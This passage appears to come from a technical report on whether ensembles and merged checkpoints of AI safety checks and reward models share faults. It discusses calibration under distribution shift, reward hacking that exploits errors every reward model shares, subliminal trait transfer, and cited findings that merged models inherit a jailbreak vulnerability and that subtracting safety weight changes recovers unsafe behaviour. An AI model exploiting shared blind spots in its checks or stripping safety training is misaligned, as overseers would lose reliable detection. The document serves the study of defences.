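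An ensemble could help with an unfamiliar case if one member still flags it, or if the members' average confidence falls far enough for the team to send it to a human. Most studies of ensembles under shift look at confidence by measuring calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated check is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time.

### Measuring calibration

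The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

Here nₛ is the number of answers in bin s and N is the total. Suppose a check sorts 100 cases into harmful and harmless. It is 90% confident in 80 of its answers and gets 72 of them right, so that bin has no gap. It is 70% confident in the other 20 but gets 10 right, which is a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

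The Brier score grades each answer separately. For every possible answer y, it takes the probability p(y) that the model gave and compares it with o(y), which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = Σ (p(y) − o(y))²

An answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.02 if it is right and 1.62 if it is wrong. At 70% confidence, the scores are 0.18 and 0.98. The check in the example has an average score of 0.26.

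Lower is better on both measures, but they can rank checks differently. If half the cases are harmful, a check that always gives a 50% chance of harm has a perfect ECE of 0, although it can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Its Brier score is 0.5, which is worse than that of the check in the example.

### Corrupted images and unfamiliar text

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They trained image classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on corrupted copies. There were 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. The main methods were:

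- a single network;
- temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen on ordinary data so that confidence matches accuracy;
- dropout, which averages predictions over many random draws;
- variational inference, which learns a bell curve for each weight and averages over draws from it;
- a deep ensemble of ten networks.

Dropout and variational inference both sample around one solution, so the comparison is relevant to connected ensembles. The table gives results over all 80 combinations of corruption and intensity. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the combinations exceeded.

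| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – |
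| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased, but the deep ensemble deteriorated least. Dropout was about as well calibrated as the deep ensemble in the median CIFAR-10 case, but clearly worse in the harder ones. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild corruption, but lost much of its benefit as the corruption became more severe. A team that calibrates a check on familiar data therefore can't assume the check's confidence will be as reliable on unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

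Ovadia and colleagues also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Deep ensembles did best on a text task too, in which a small language model classified newsgroup posts and was then tested on posts from groups absent from its training data. On handwritten digits, however, variational inference did best under heavy shift. On advertising data with randomly replaced entries, the deep ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097.

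A test on bacterial DNA is closer to a safety check. The classifiers were trained on 10 classes of bacteria, then tested on a mix of these and 60 classes they had not seen, for which any prediction was wrong. Deep ensembles again did best, but even their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### How far members diverge on foreign images

Fort and colleagues attributed the success of deep ensembles to the variety of their members. If several networks make the same overconfident prediction, their average is just as overconfident, so averaging lowers confidence only when the members differ. The researchers drew five networks by each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' predicted probabilities lie from their average and is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

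The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and then run on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. No CIFAR-10 class is correct for a house number, so ideally the ensemble members would disagree.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
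| Gaussian keeping the main directions of recent movement | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with a separate bell curve for each weight | 0.034 |

Separately trained networks diverged 2.5 times as much as checkpoints from one run and 11 times as much as draws from the simplest Gaussian. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between separate runs and the other methods grew as the corruption became more intense. Networks from one region already disagree less than separately trained ones on ordinary images, and these results suggest that the gap is wider on unfamiliar ones.

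The members of an ensemble can all make similarly uncertain predictions, so low divergence alone does not mean that the ensemble is overconfident. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* therefore reports accuracy and calibration alongside divergence. It compares 18-layer ResNets on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, images with the heaviest corruption, and house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, corrupted | Divergence, house numbers |
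|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble, whose members share nearly all their weights, was almost as overconfident as a single network. The deep ensemble was much better calibrated, but it made only 4% fewer errors than a single network on corrupted images, compared with 19% fewer on ordinary images.

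If several networks were each right 56% of the time, erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes, a vote among them would be right well over 60% of the time. The deep ensemble was right 57.5% of the time, which suggests that its members' errors overlapped heavily. In this test, separate training lowered the ensemble's confidence in its wrong answers but corrected few of them. That helps a team that sends uncertain cases to a human, but does little for one that acts on every answer.

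Divergence also improved the detection of foreign images less than one might expect. The deep ensemble gave a random house-number image a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image 92.4% of the time. The single network did so 89.3% of the time and dropout 88.4%, even though dropout's members diverged.

Sharing weights matters less on some other tasks. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) covers predicting numbers from tables of data, where BatchEnsemble came close to deep ensembles even under shift. However, a single model had the best calibration on one of its two datasets, so an ensemble may have little to gain on that task.

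### Simplex ensembles on corrupted images

The strongest evidence for sampling from low-loss regions comes from Benton and colleagues, whose simplex ensembles outperformed deep ensembles on both corrupted and ordinary images. They tested 18 types of corruption of CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing intensity. The other methods they compared included MultiSWAG, which extends SWAG to several training runs. Under Gaussian corruption, the case they highlight, the simplex ensemble was the most accurate at every intensity. All the methods were badly overconfident, so the researchers applied temperature scaling to each. After scaling, the simplex ensemble also assigned the highest average log probability to the correct answers.

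As in the tests on ordinary images, these ensembles contained several separately trained networks, each with its own simplex, so the result does not show that one region can replace separate training runs. The simplex ensembles also averaged 25 sampled networks, so they needed more computation per prediction than a deep ensemble of a few members.

Fort and colleagues measured how much local sampling and separate training each help on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. They compared a single network, local samples around it, a deep ensemble, and a deep ensemble with local samples around every member. Both methods helped, and combining them helped most. On CIFAR-10, separate training contributed more of the gain.

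Benton and colleagues also found that sampling from a connected low-loss region does not always produce a much better ensemble. When they averaged networks from simplexes that joined separately trained solutions, the ensembles improved only somewhat on their baselines, even on ordinary test images. With an image transformer, the low-loss simplex was tiny, its networks were less diverse, and averaging them improved very little on the original model. The gains on older image classifiers may therefore not carry over to transformer-based checks.

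### Whether one larger model would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that deep ensembles outperform their individual members when the inputs shift. But they argue that a single larger network can achieve the same gains, and that the ensemble's diversity gives no special protection against unfamiliar inputs.

Their argument starts from the fact that an ensemble can be unsure for two reasons: each member may be unsure, or the members may differ. Measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p(y)². Then

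U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance between the members

For instance, if one check gives a 90% chance of harm and another gives 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The average prediction is 70%, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The 0.08 difference between 0.42 and 0.34 is the variance between the two predictions.

Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members differed more on shifted images overall because each member was less sure there. At any given level of average member uncertainty, the variance among members was almost the same on familiar and shifted images, so it added little to average uncertainty as a signal of unfamiliar input.

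This matters for any team that treats disagreement as a warning, because if every member is confident about an unfamiliar harmful case, the members will on average disagree no more than they do about a familiar case with the same confidence. The figures in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* fit this account. Its deep ensemble's total uncertainty, measured by entropy, was 1.9 times a single network's on ordinary images, 1.8 times on heavily corrupted ones and 1.7 times on house numbers. Ensembling raised uncertainty by a similar factor on all three, rather than by a larger factor on the unfamiliar images.

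Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs collected in the same way. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet for the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Finally, they found that ensembles did no better under shift than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Among 137 single CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on ordinary images largely determined accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same relationship, as did ensembles of different architectures.

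*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this claim for random feature models, which are simple models whose early layers stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the last layer. When these models have more features than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), averaging infinitely many of them gives exactly the same prediction as one infinitely wide model on every input, however unfamiliar. The variance between members then measures how much predictions would change with a larger model, which need not match how unfamiliar the input is. With slight regularisation, the equality becomes approximate.

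The first reply to this objection is that a larger network does not always deliver the gain. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium to heavy shift. Abe and colleagues claim only that a suitably chosen single model can match an ensemble, so this result does not contradict them. They say that training such a model is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a simple and reliable way to improve a network.

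Language models are another counterexample, at least on familiar text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. Extrapolating from four model sizes, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models were added, or 3.27 after tuning the models for use in an ensemble. An ensemble of three such models already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model.

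The theory does not cover these language models, the larger of which performed best with about 30 times the usual regularisation. But Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A single model could therefore hold most of what the ensemble had learned, although ordinary training did not produce such a model. These loss figures do not measure how the models behave when the inputs shift.

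For redundant checks, the most important reply is that Abe and colleagues compared a larger model with an ensemble's averaged prediction. Separate members can each raise an alarm, whereas a single model gives only one verdict. Whether that is worth the extra compute depends on how often the members all miss the same problem, which the comparison did not measure. The objection is much stronger against a team that only averages its members' predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from training several times as much, so a fair test gives the single model the same compute as the whole ensemble.

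Forcing members to differ would also be the wrong response. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging it was often harmless. Those results are also for averaged predictions, so they don't show whether diversity would help checks that can each raise an alarm.

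### Scanners, cameras and clouds

Artificial corruption may be a poor guide to the input changes that occur in use. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and new wildlife camera locations. They built each ensemble from three of these models, chosen at random. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their average member, whichever calibration method was used.

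Earlier research found that deep ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members. This makes sense, because averaging predictions that differ lowers confidence. Lower confidence helps when the members are overconfident, as networks tend to be under shift, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. For a similar reason, it matters whether temperature scaling comes before or after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues got better calibration under shift when they scaled each member before averaging, and often better calibration on familiar images when they scaled afterwards.

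The best-calibrated ensembles were made of classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. These ensembles could combine different architectures and pretrained models, so the result is only weak evidence about ensembles from one low-loss region. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable for small test sets, which is a particular problem for rare harmful cases.

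All these methods can fail under harder shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers built on pretrained models of satellite images. Under medium artificial cloud cover, one model had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling on clear images did not lower it (0.403). Ensembles of separately trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a pretrained model's internal activity as input, helped somewhat but were still badly calibrated.

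### Good calibration with shared misses

The members of an ensemble can all be perfectly calibrated and still miss the same cases. Suppose five members each classify 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Half of the harmful requests use a nickname that none of the members recognises. Every member gives these 50 requests, along with 4,950 harmless ones, a 99% chance of being harmless, and classifies the other 5,000 correctly with complete confidence.

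Of the 5,000 requests that the checks rate as 99% likely to be harmless, exactly 99% are harmless. The ECE is therefore zero for each check and for their average, and the Brier score is about 0.01. Yet all five checks miss the same 50 harmful requests, half of the total. Because the checks agree completely, comparing them doesn't reveal these errors. Flagging every request with at least a 1% chance of harm would catch the 50, but it would also flag 4,950 harmless requests.

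Now suppose each check instead missed its own random half of the harmful requests, with the same confidence as before. Each check's ECE and Brier score would be the same, but only about 3% of the harmful requests would get past all five. Calibration measured one check at a time cannot distinguish these two ensembles.

Shift makes the first ensemble much more dangerous without raising its calibration error to an alarming level. If the nickname becomes popular and requests using it rise from 50 to 500, all five checks miss 500 of the 550 harmful requests, or 91%. Because the ECE averages over all requests and most are harmless, it rises only to 0.04, close to the deep ensemble's median on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

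To find such misses, a team has to collect harmful cases that differ from the training data and count how many get past every member. Ovadia et al. and Benton et al. report accuracy and confidence under shift, but not how often all the members of an ensemble were wrong together. They also tested accidental corruptions, such as blur or snow. Inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead several others as well, so a joint miss rate measured on accidental shifts will probably underestimate the rate for a check that faces an opponent.

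## Do merged checkpoints and models fine-tuned from one parent share faults?

The ensembles described so far combine predictions, but a team can combine weights instead. A merged checkpoint is one model whose weights are an average or other mixture of several source models' weights. Merging five checking models into one cuts the compute needed to run them by four fifths, but the merged model gives one prediction instead of five, so no other member can catch its errors.

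Merging usually needs models with a common ancestor, such as fine-tuned copies of one pretrained parent, because such copies often share a basin. This ancestor is also a likely source of shared faults. In AI alignment, the closest test of this comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They provide a close test because the training pushes the language model toward answers that they score too highly.

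### Why a merged model behaves like the average of its sources

Let w₁, …, w_M be the weights of M source models, w̄ their average, and δₘ = wₘ − w̄ the distance and direction from the average to model m. For a small δₘ, the output f on an input x changes almost in proportion to the change in weights:

f(x, wₘ) = f(x, w̄) + g(x) · δₘ + terms of order |δₘ|²

Here g(x) is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. The δₘ add up to zero, because they are distances from an average. Averaging the equation over all M models therefore removes the middle term:

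average of f(x, wₘ) = f(x, w̄) + terms of order |δₘ|²

The left side is the ensemble's averaged prediction, and f(x, w̄) is the merged model's prediction. The two are nearly equal if the source models lie close together.

The same closeness limits how much the source models can differ. To first order, the outputs of two of them differ by g(x) · (w₁ − w₂), which shrinks as their weights get closer. For example, if a network has one weight w and output w², sources at 0.9 and 1.1 have outputs of 0.81 and 1.21. These average 1.01, while the merged model, at w = 1, outputs 1.00. If the sources are five times as far apart, at 0.5 and 1.5, their outputs differ by 2.0 instead of 0.4. But their average is now 1.25 while the merged model's output is still 1.00, so the error of the approximation is 25 times as large. At intermediate distances, the source models may differ noticeably while merging still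 works.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen training settings. At low learning rates, averaging two models' weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging their predictions, but neither method did especially well. At moderate rates, both methods gave high accuracy. At high rates, averaging predictions worked better than averaging weights, presumably because some models had left the shared low-loss region.

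Their "uniform soup" averages the weights of all 72 models. The "greedy soup" starts with the most accurate model and tries the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if it doesn't lower the soup's accuracy on held-out images. The last column below is the average over five test sets with natural distribution shifts, such as sketches.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
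| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble, predictions averaged | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The soups came close to the ensembles on ordinary images and slightly beat them under distribution shift, while taking only as much compute to run as a single model. Merging is therefore a good choice for a team that only averages its models' predictions.

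### What averaging cannot remove

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out which errors merging reduces. For squared error, the expected error of a merged model on an input is

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + terms of order |δ|²

The bias is the gap between the right answer and the average answer over all the models that the training procedure can produce. The variance measures how much individual models deviate from that average, and the covariance measures how much two models deviate from it together. If ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, the middle terms for M models become (variance/M)(1 + (M − 1)ρ), which contains the same factor used in Kish's effective number of votes. With five models and a ρ of 0.7, merging removes 24% of the variance and none of the bias.

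Bias is the term that matters most for redundant checks, since it includes any fault that every run of the recipe reproduces. Ramé and colleagues link it to distribution shifts that change the relation between inputs and correct answers. In their example, a set of coloured digits, colour indicates the answer during training but misleads at test time. Weight averaging failed there because every source model had learned to use colour. Averaging helped when the inputs looked unfamiliar but the relation stayed the same, a shift that mainly raises the variance.

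DiWA merges models from separate fine-tuning runs, instead of checkpoints from one run, to lower the covariance. The researchers used a dataset of objects in four visual styles, training on three and testing on the fourth. For each pair of models, they divided the number of differing errors by the number of simultaneous errors, and this ratio was higher for models from separate runs. Both kinds of average performed alike with few models, but the average from separate runs gradually performed better than the other as the researchers added more.

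Merging improved accuracy modestly. On DomainBed, a benchmark of five such datasets, a single fine-tuned model averaged 65.6%, a merge of checkpoints from one run 67.1%, a merge of 20 separate runs 67.6%, and a merge of 60 runs 68.0%. The separate runs needed the same starting weights and fairly similar settings, and when Ramé and colleagues relaxed either condition, the merged model could be worse than its sources. These conditions exclude the more distant models, which would be most likely to have different faults.

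### A merged model on a panel beside its sources

Suppose a team has two fine-tuned checks and adds their merged checkpoint as a third. Each check scores how harmful a request is and flags it at 0.5 or above. If the approximation holds, the merged check's score is the average of the other two, so it can't reach 0.5 when both of those are below 0.5. The merged check therefore catches nothing new if the ensemble already flags a request whenever any one check does.

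A majority vote among the three checks doesn't make the merged check more useful. If the two source checks agree, the merged check agrees with them. If they disagree, the merged check breaks the tie. The panel's verdict is therefore always the merged check's verdict, and the team could run that model alone.

Replacing the sources with the merged check means missing some alarms, because the merged check, like any average, can let through a request that only one source flags.

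These results depend on the approximation, which is weakest for scores near the threshold and for source models that lie far apart. Ramé and colleagues found that merged models were slightly but consistently more accurate than ensembles of the same source models, so the second-order terms can help. A merged check may therefore occasionally catch a case that all its sources miss. The study's accuracy figures don't show how often this happens, so a team would have to count such cases before treating the merged check as an extra vote.

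Merging is more useful for freeing compute. A team running five sibling checks could merge them into one and use the saved compute to run a different kind of check. The team would lose the alarms that only one sibling raises, but it would gain a check with different faults.

### Does merging pass on unsafe behaviour or dilute it?

If all M source models are fine-tuned copies of a parent with weights w₀, each can be written as w₀ + τₘ, where τₘ is the change made by fine-tuning. Their average is

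w̄ = w₀ + (1/M) · (τ₁ + … + τ_M)

Averaging M models fine-tuned from one parent keeps the parent's weights in full and scales each model's own change by 1/M. To first order, merging therefore dilutes a fault that arose in one fine-tuning run but leaves the parent's faults unchanged, unless fine-tuning had corrected them. Merging can also dilute safety training, since that is a change made by fine-tuning.

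Studies of merged language models fit this description fairly well. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its pretrained parent in varying proportions. As the parent's share rose, scores on a test of toxic writing fell towards the parent's level of about 43% to 60% safe. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such a mixture must be at least as safe as the parent. The measurements are consistent with this, but mixing weights doesn't guarantee it, because a network whose weights lie between those of two others can behave unlike either.

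Dilution can also make a model safer. Fine-tuning a model as an expert in a technical field can remove some of its safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues added back part of the weight change from safety training, which made such experts safer and preserved their usefulness. *SafeMERGE* compares the layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one and merges only the layers that have drifted away from safe behaviour. Conversely, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the weight change from safety training can recover an unsafe model.

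Faults inherited from the parent are harder to weaken by merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merges of safe models refused almost all plain harmful requests but inherited a vulnerability from their shared pretrained model. Passing tests on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that merging has removed an inherited fault.

Dividing a fault by M doesn't always make it harmless, either. Suppose one source check is faulty and scores one kind of harmful request 0.05, while a sound one scores it 0.9. Merging the two gives a score of about 0.48, and the merged check misses the request. With two sound sources and one faulty one, the score is about 0.62, and the merged check catches it. Whether one faulty source makes the merged check fail depends on how confident its errors are and how many sound models offset them.

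### Reward models that share a parent

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on pairs of answers that people have compared. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to y₁ for a prompt x is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Developers then use the scores in one of two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

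Optimising against a reward model favours answers that the model overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models protects against this only if its members don't overrate the same answers. Optimising against the ensemble in effect searches for answers that they all overrate, so it is a harsher test than running the ensemble on a fixed set of cases.

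Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got encouraging results from ensemble members with a common parent. They fine-tuned five reward models from one Pythia model on the same data, varying only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the small output layer. In place of human judgement, they used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion weights, to label the training data and score the final answers. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

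They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Taking the lowest score is like letting any member trigger an alarm, because one low score is enough to hold an answer back.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 for diverging from the original model prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the result.

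A shared parent was thus no obstacle in this experiment, but the set-up probably made the members' errors less alike than they would be in practice. The larger reward model was right by definition, so the labels contained no systematic human error for all five members to learn. The deliberate errors were random flips, the kind of error that averaging handles best.

### New fine-tuning seeds and new pretraining seeds

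In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human judgements and separated the effect of the parent from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each parent into five reward models per task, giving 25 for each task and size. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a news article.

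On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on post summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when choosing among many answers. Given 64 summaries, two reward models from the same parent scored the same summary highest 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different parents and 1.6% for random choice.

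Next, Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models score each one's favourite. The table shows average scores for the best of 64 post summaries.

| Size of reward model (weights) | Score from the model that chose | Score from a model with the same parent | Score from a model with a different parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

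At the largest size, a sibling scored the chosen summary 0.25 points below its original score, and a model from a different parent scored it 0.53 points below. Siblings therefore revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as unrelated models did, and less than a third as much at the two smaller sizes. Even the unrelated model's score may be too high, since both models learned from the same preference data.

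The choice of parent also affected how well ensembles worked. In the next table, each ensemble averages the scores of its five members. The system chose from 64 post summaries or 32 assistant answers. The win rate is how often the selected answer beats one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Same parent, five fine-tuning seeds | Five parents |
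|---|---|---|---|
| Post summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Post summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Post summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, changing only the fine-tuning seed gave about 40% of the gain from changing the parent, and on assistant answers it gave 50% to 70%. Models fine-tuned from the same parent are therefore worth having, but for these tasks they only partly replace models with separate parents. Pretraining a new parent is far more expensive than another fine-tuning run.

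Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the ensembles. For the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the penalty for moving away from the original model, from 0.05 to 0.025, lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with five reward models fine-tuned from one parent using different seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five from different parents. The ensemble with a shared parent started higher than the single model but ended almost as low.

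The judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some tests at the largest size with a different judge, PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the first judge had. When PaLM 2 judged assistant answers chosen by best-of-n, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

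### Errors that every member shared

Even five parents didn't prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which training had changed the answers and compared ensembles of five parents with their members. On each task, they found changes that the members agreed in rewarding:

- Assistant answers increasingly took the form of lists. The share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
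- Post summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. People had shown a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which training greatly amplified.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less is less likely to contradict the article. Both kinds of ensemble improved little on a single model here.

Neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement can stop this kind of failure, because the members overrate the same answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, into areas where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

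The five parents had different seeds but the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data for fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a new pretraining seed removes some shared errors, but not which of the other shared factors caused the rest. The summary lengths suggest that the preference data was a cause. The lists are harder to attribute to that data, since people hadn't favoured them.

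Much of the later work has reduced the computing resources that reward ensembles need by sharing more between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives all the members one language model and a separate final layer each, then takes the lowest score. If h(x, y) is the shared model's internal summary of a prompt and an answer, member m's score is aₘ · h(x, y), where aₘ are the weights of its final layer. When two answers have the same h, each member gives them the same score. Adding final layers therefore cannot help the ensemble detect anything that the shared model fails to represent.

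WARM, which another group led by Ramé proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging had considered only models with different fine-tuning seeds, not different parents. Under the first-order expansion, the merged model should behave roughly like the mean rule, with a fifth of the compute needed to run five models. But it gives only one score, which rules out taking the lowest of five scores or penalising disagreement, the two rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues when labels were noisy. It also can't correct a preference for long summaries that all its source models share.

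A scoring model can pass its quirks to the model it trains. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a preference for one animal over another scored outputs made only of syllables or numbers. The trained model picked up the judge's preference in 18 of 48 tested combinations of model, judging method, output type and pair of animals. The effects were small. For scale, a transfer score of 0.035 changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, according to the paper.

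### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The experiment with judges builds on a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues, which they named subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the original experiment has four steps:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else.
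3. A "student" model, which never sees the prompt about cats, fine-tunes on these numbers.
4. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. In their experiments, it did not appear between models with independently chosen starting weights, and they gave a theoretical reason why shared starting weights should matter.

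The expansion used for merging makes the reason easier to see. Let teacher and student both start from weights w₀, and let a small change τ give the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about g(x) · τ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

η · (g(x) · τ) · g(x)

where η is a positive step size. The component of this step in the direction of τ is proportional to (g(x) · τ)², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the change that produced the trait and usually moves it somewhat closer. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, and the argument no longer applies. It also covers only small changes, so it doesn't say how strong the effect will be after full training.

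Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes small added matrices. The rank of these matrices sets how many independent directions of change they allow. The preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher ranks and vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with Qwen's usual opening instruction, it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that instruction and 12.9% when tested without it.

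Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. For the table, they trained many students on teachers' numbers and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column shows the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

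| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
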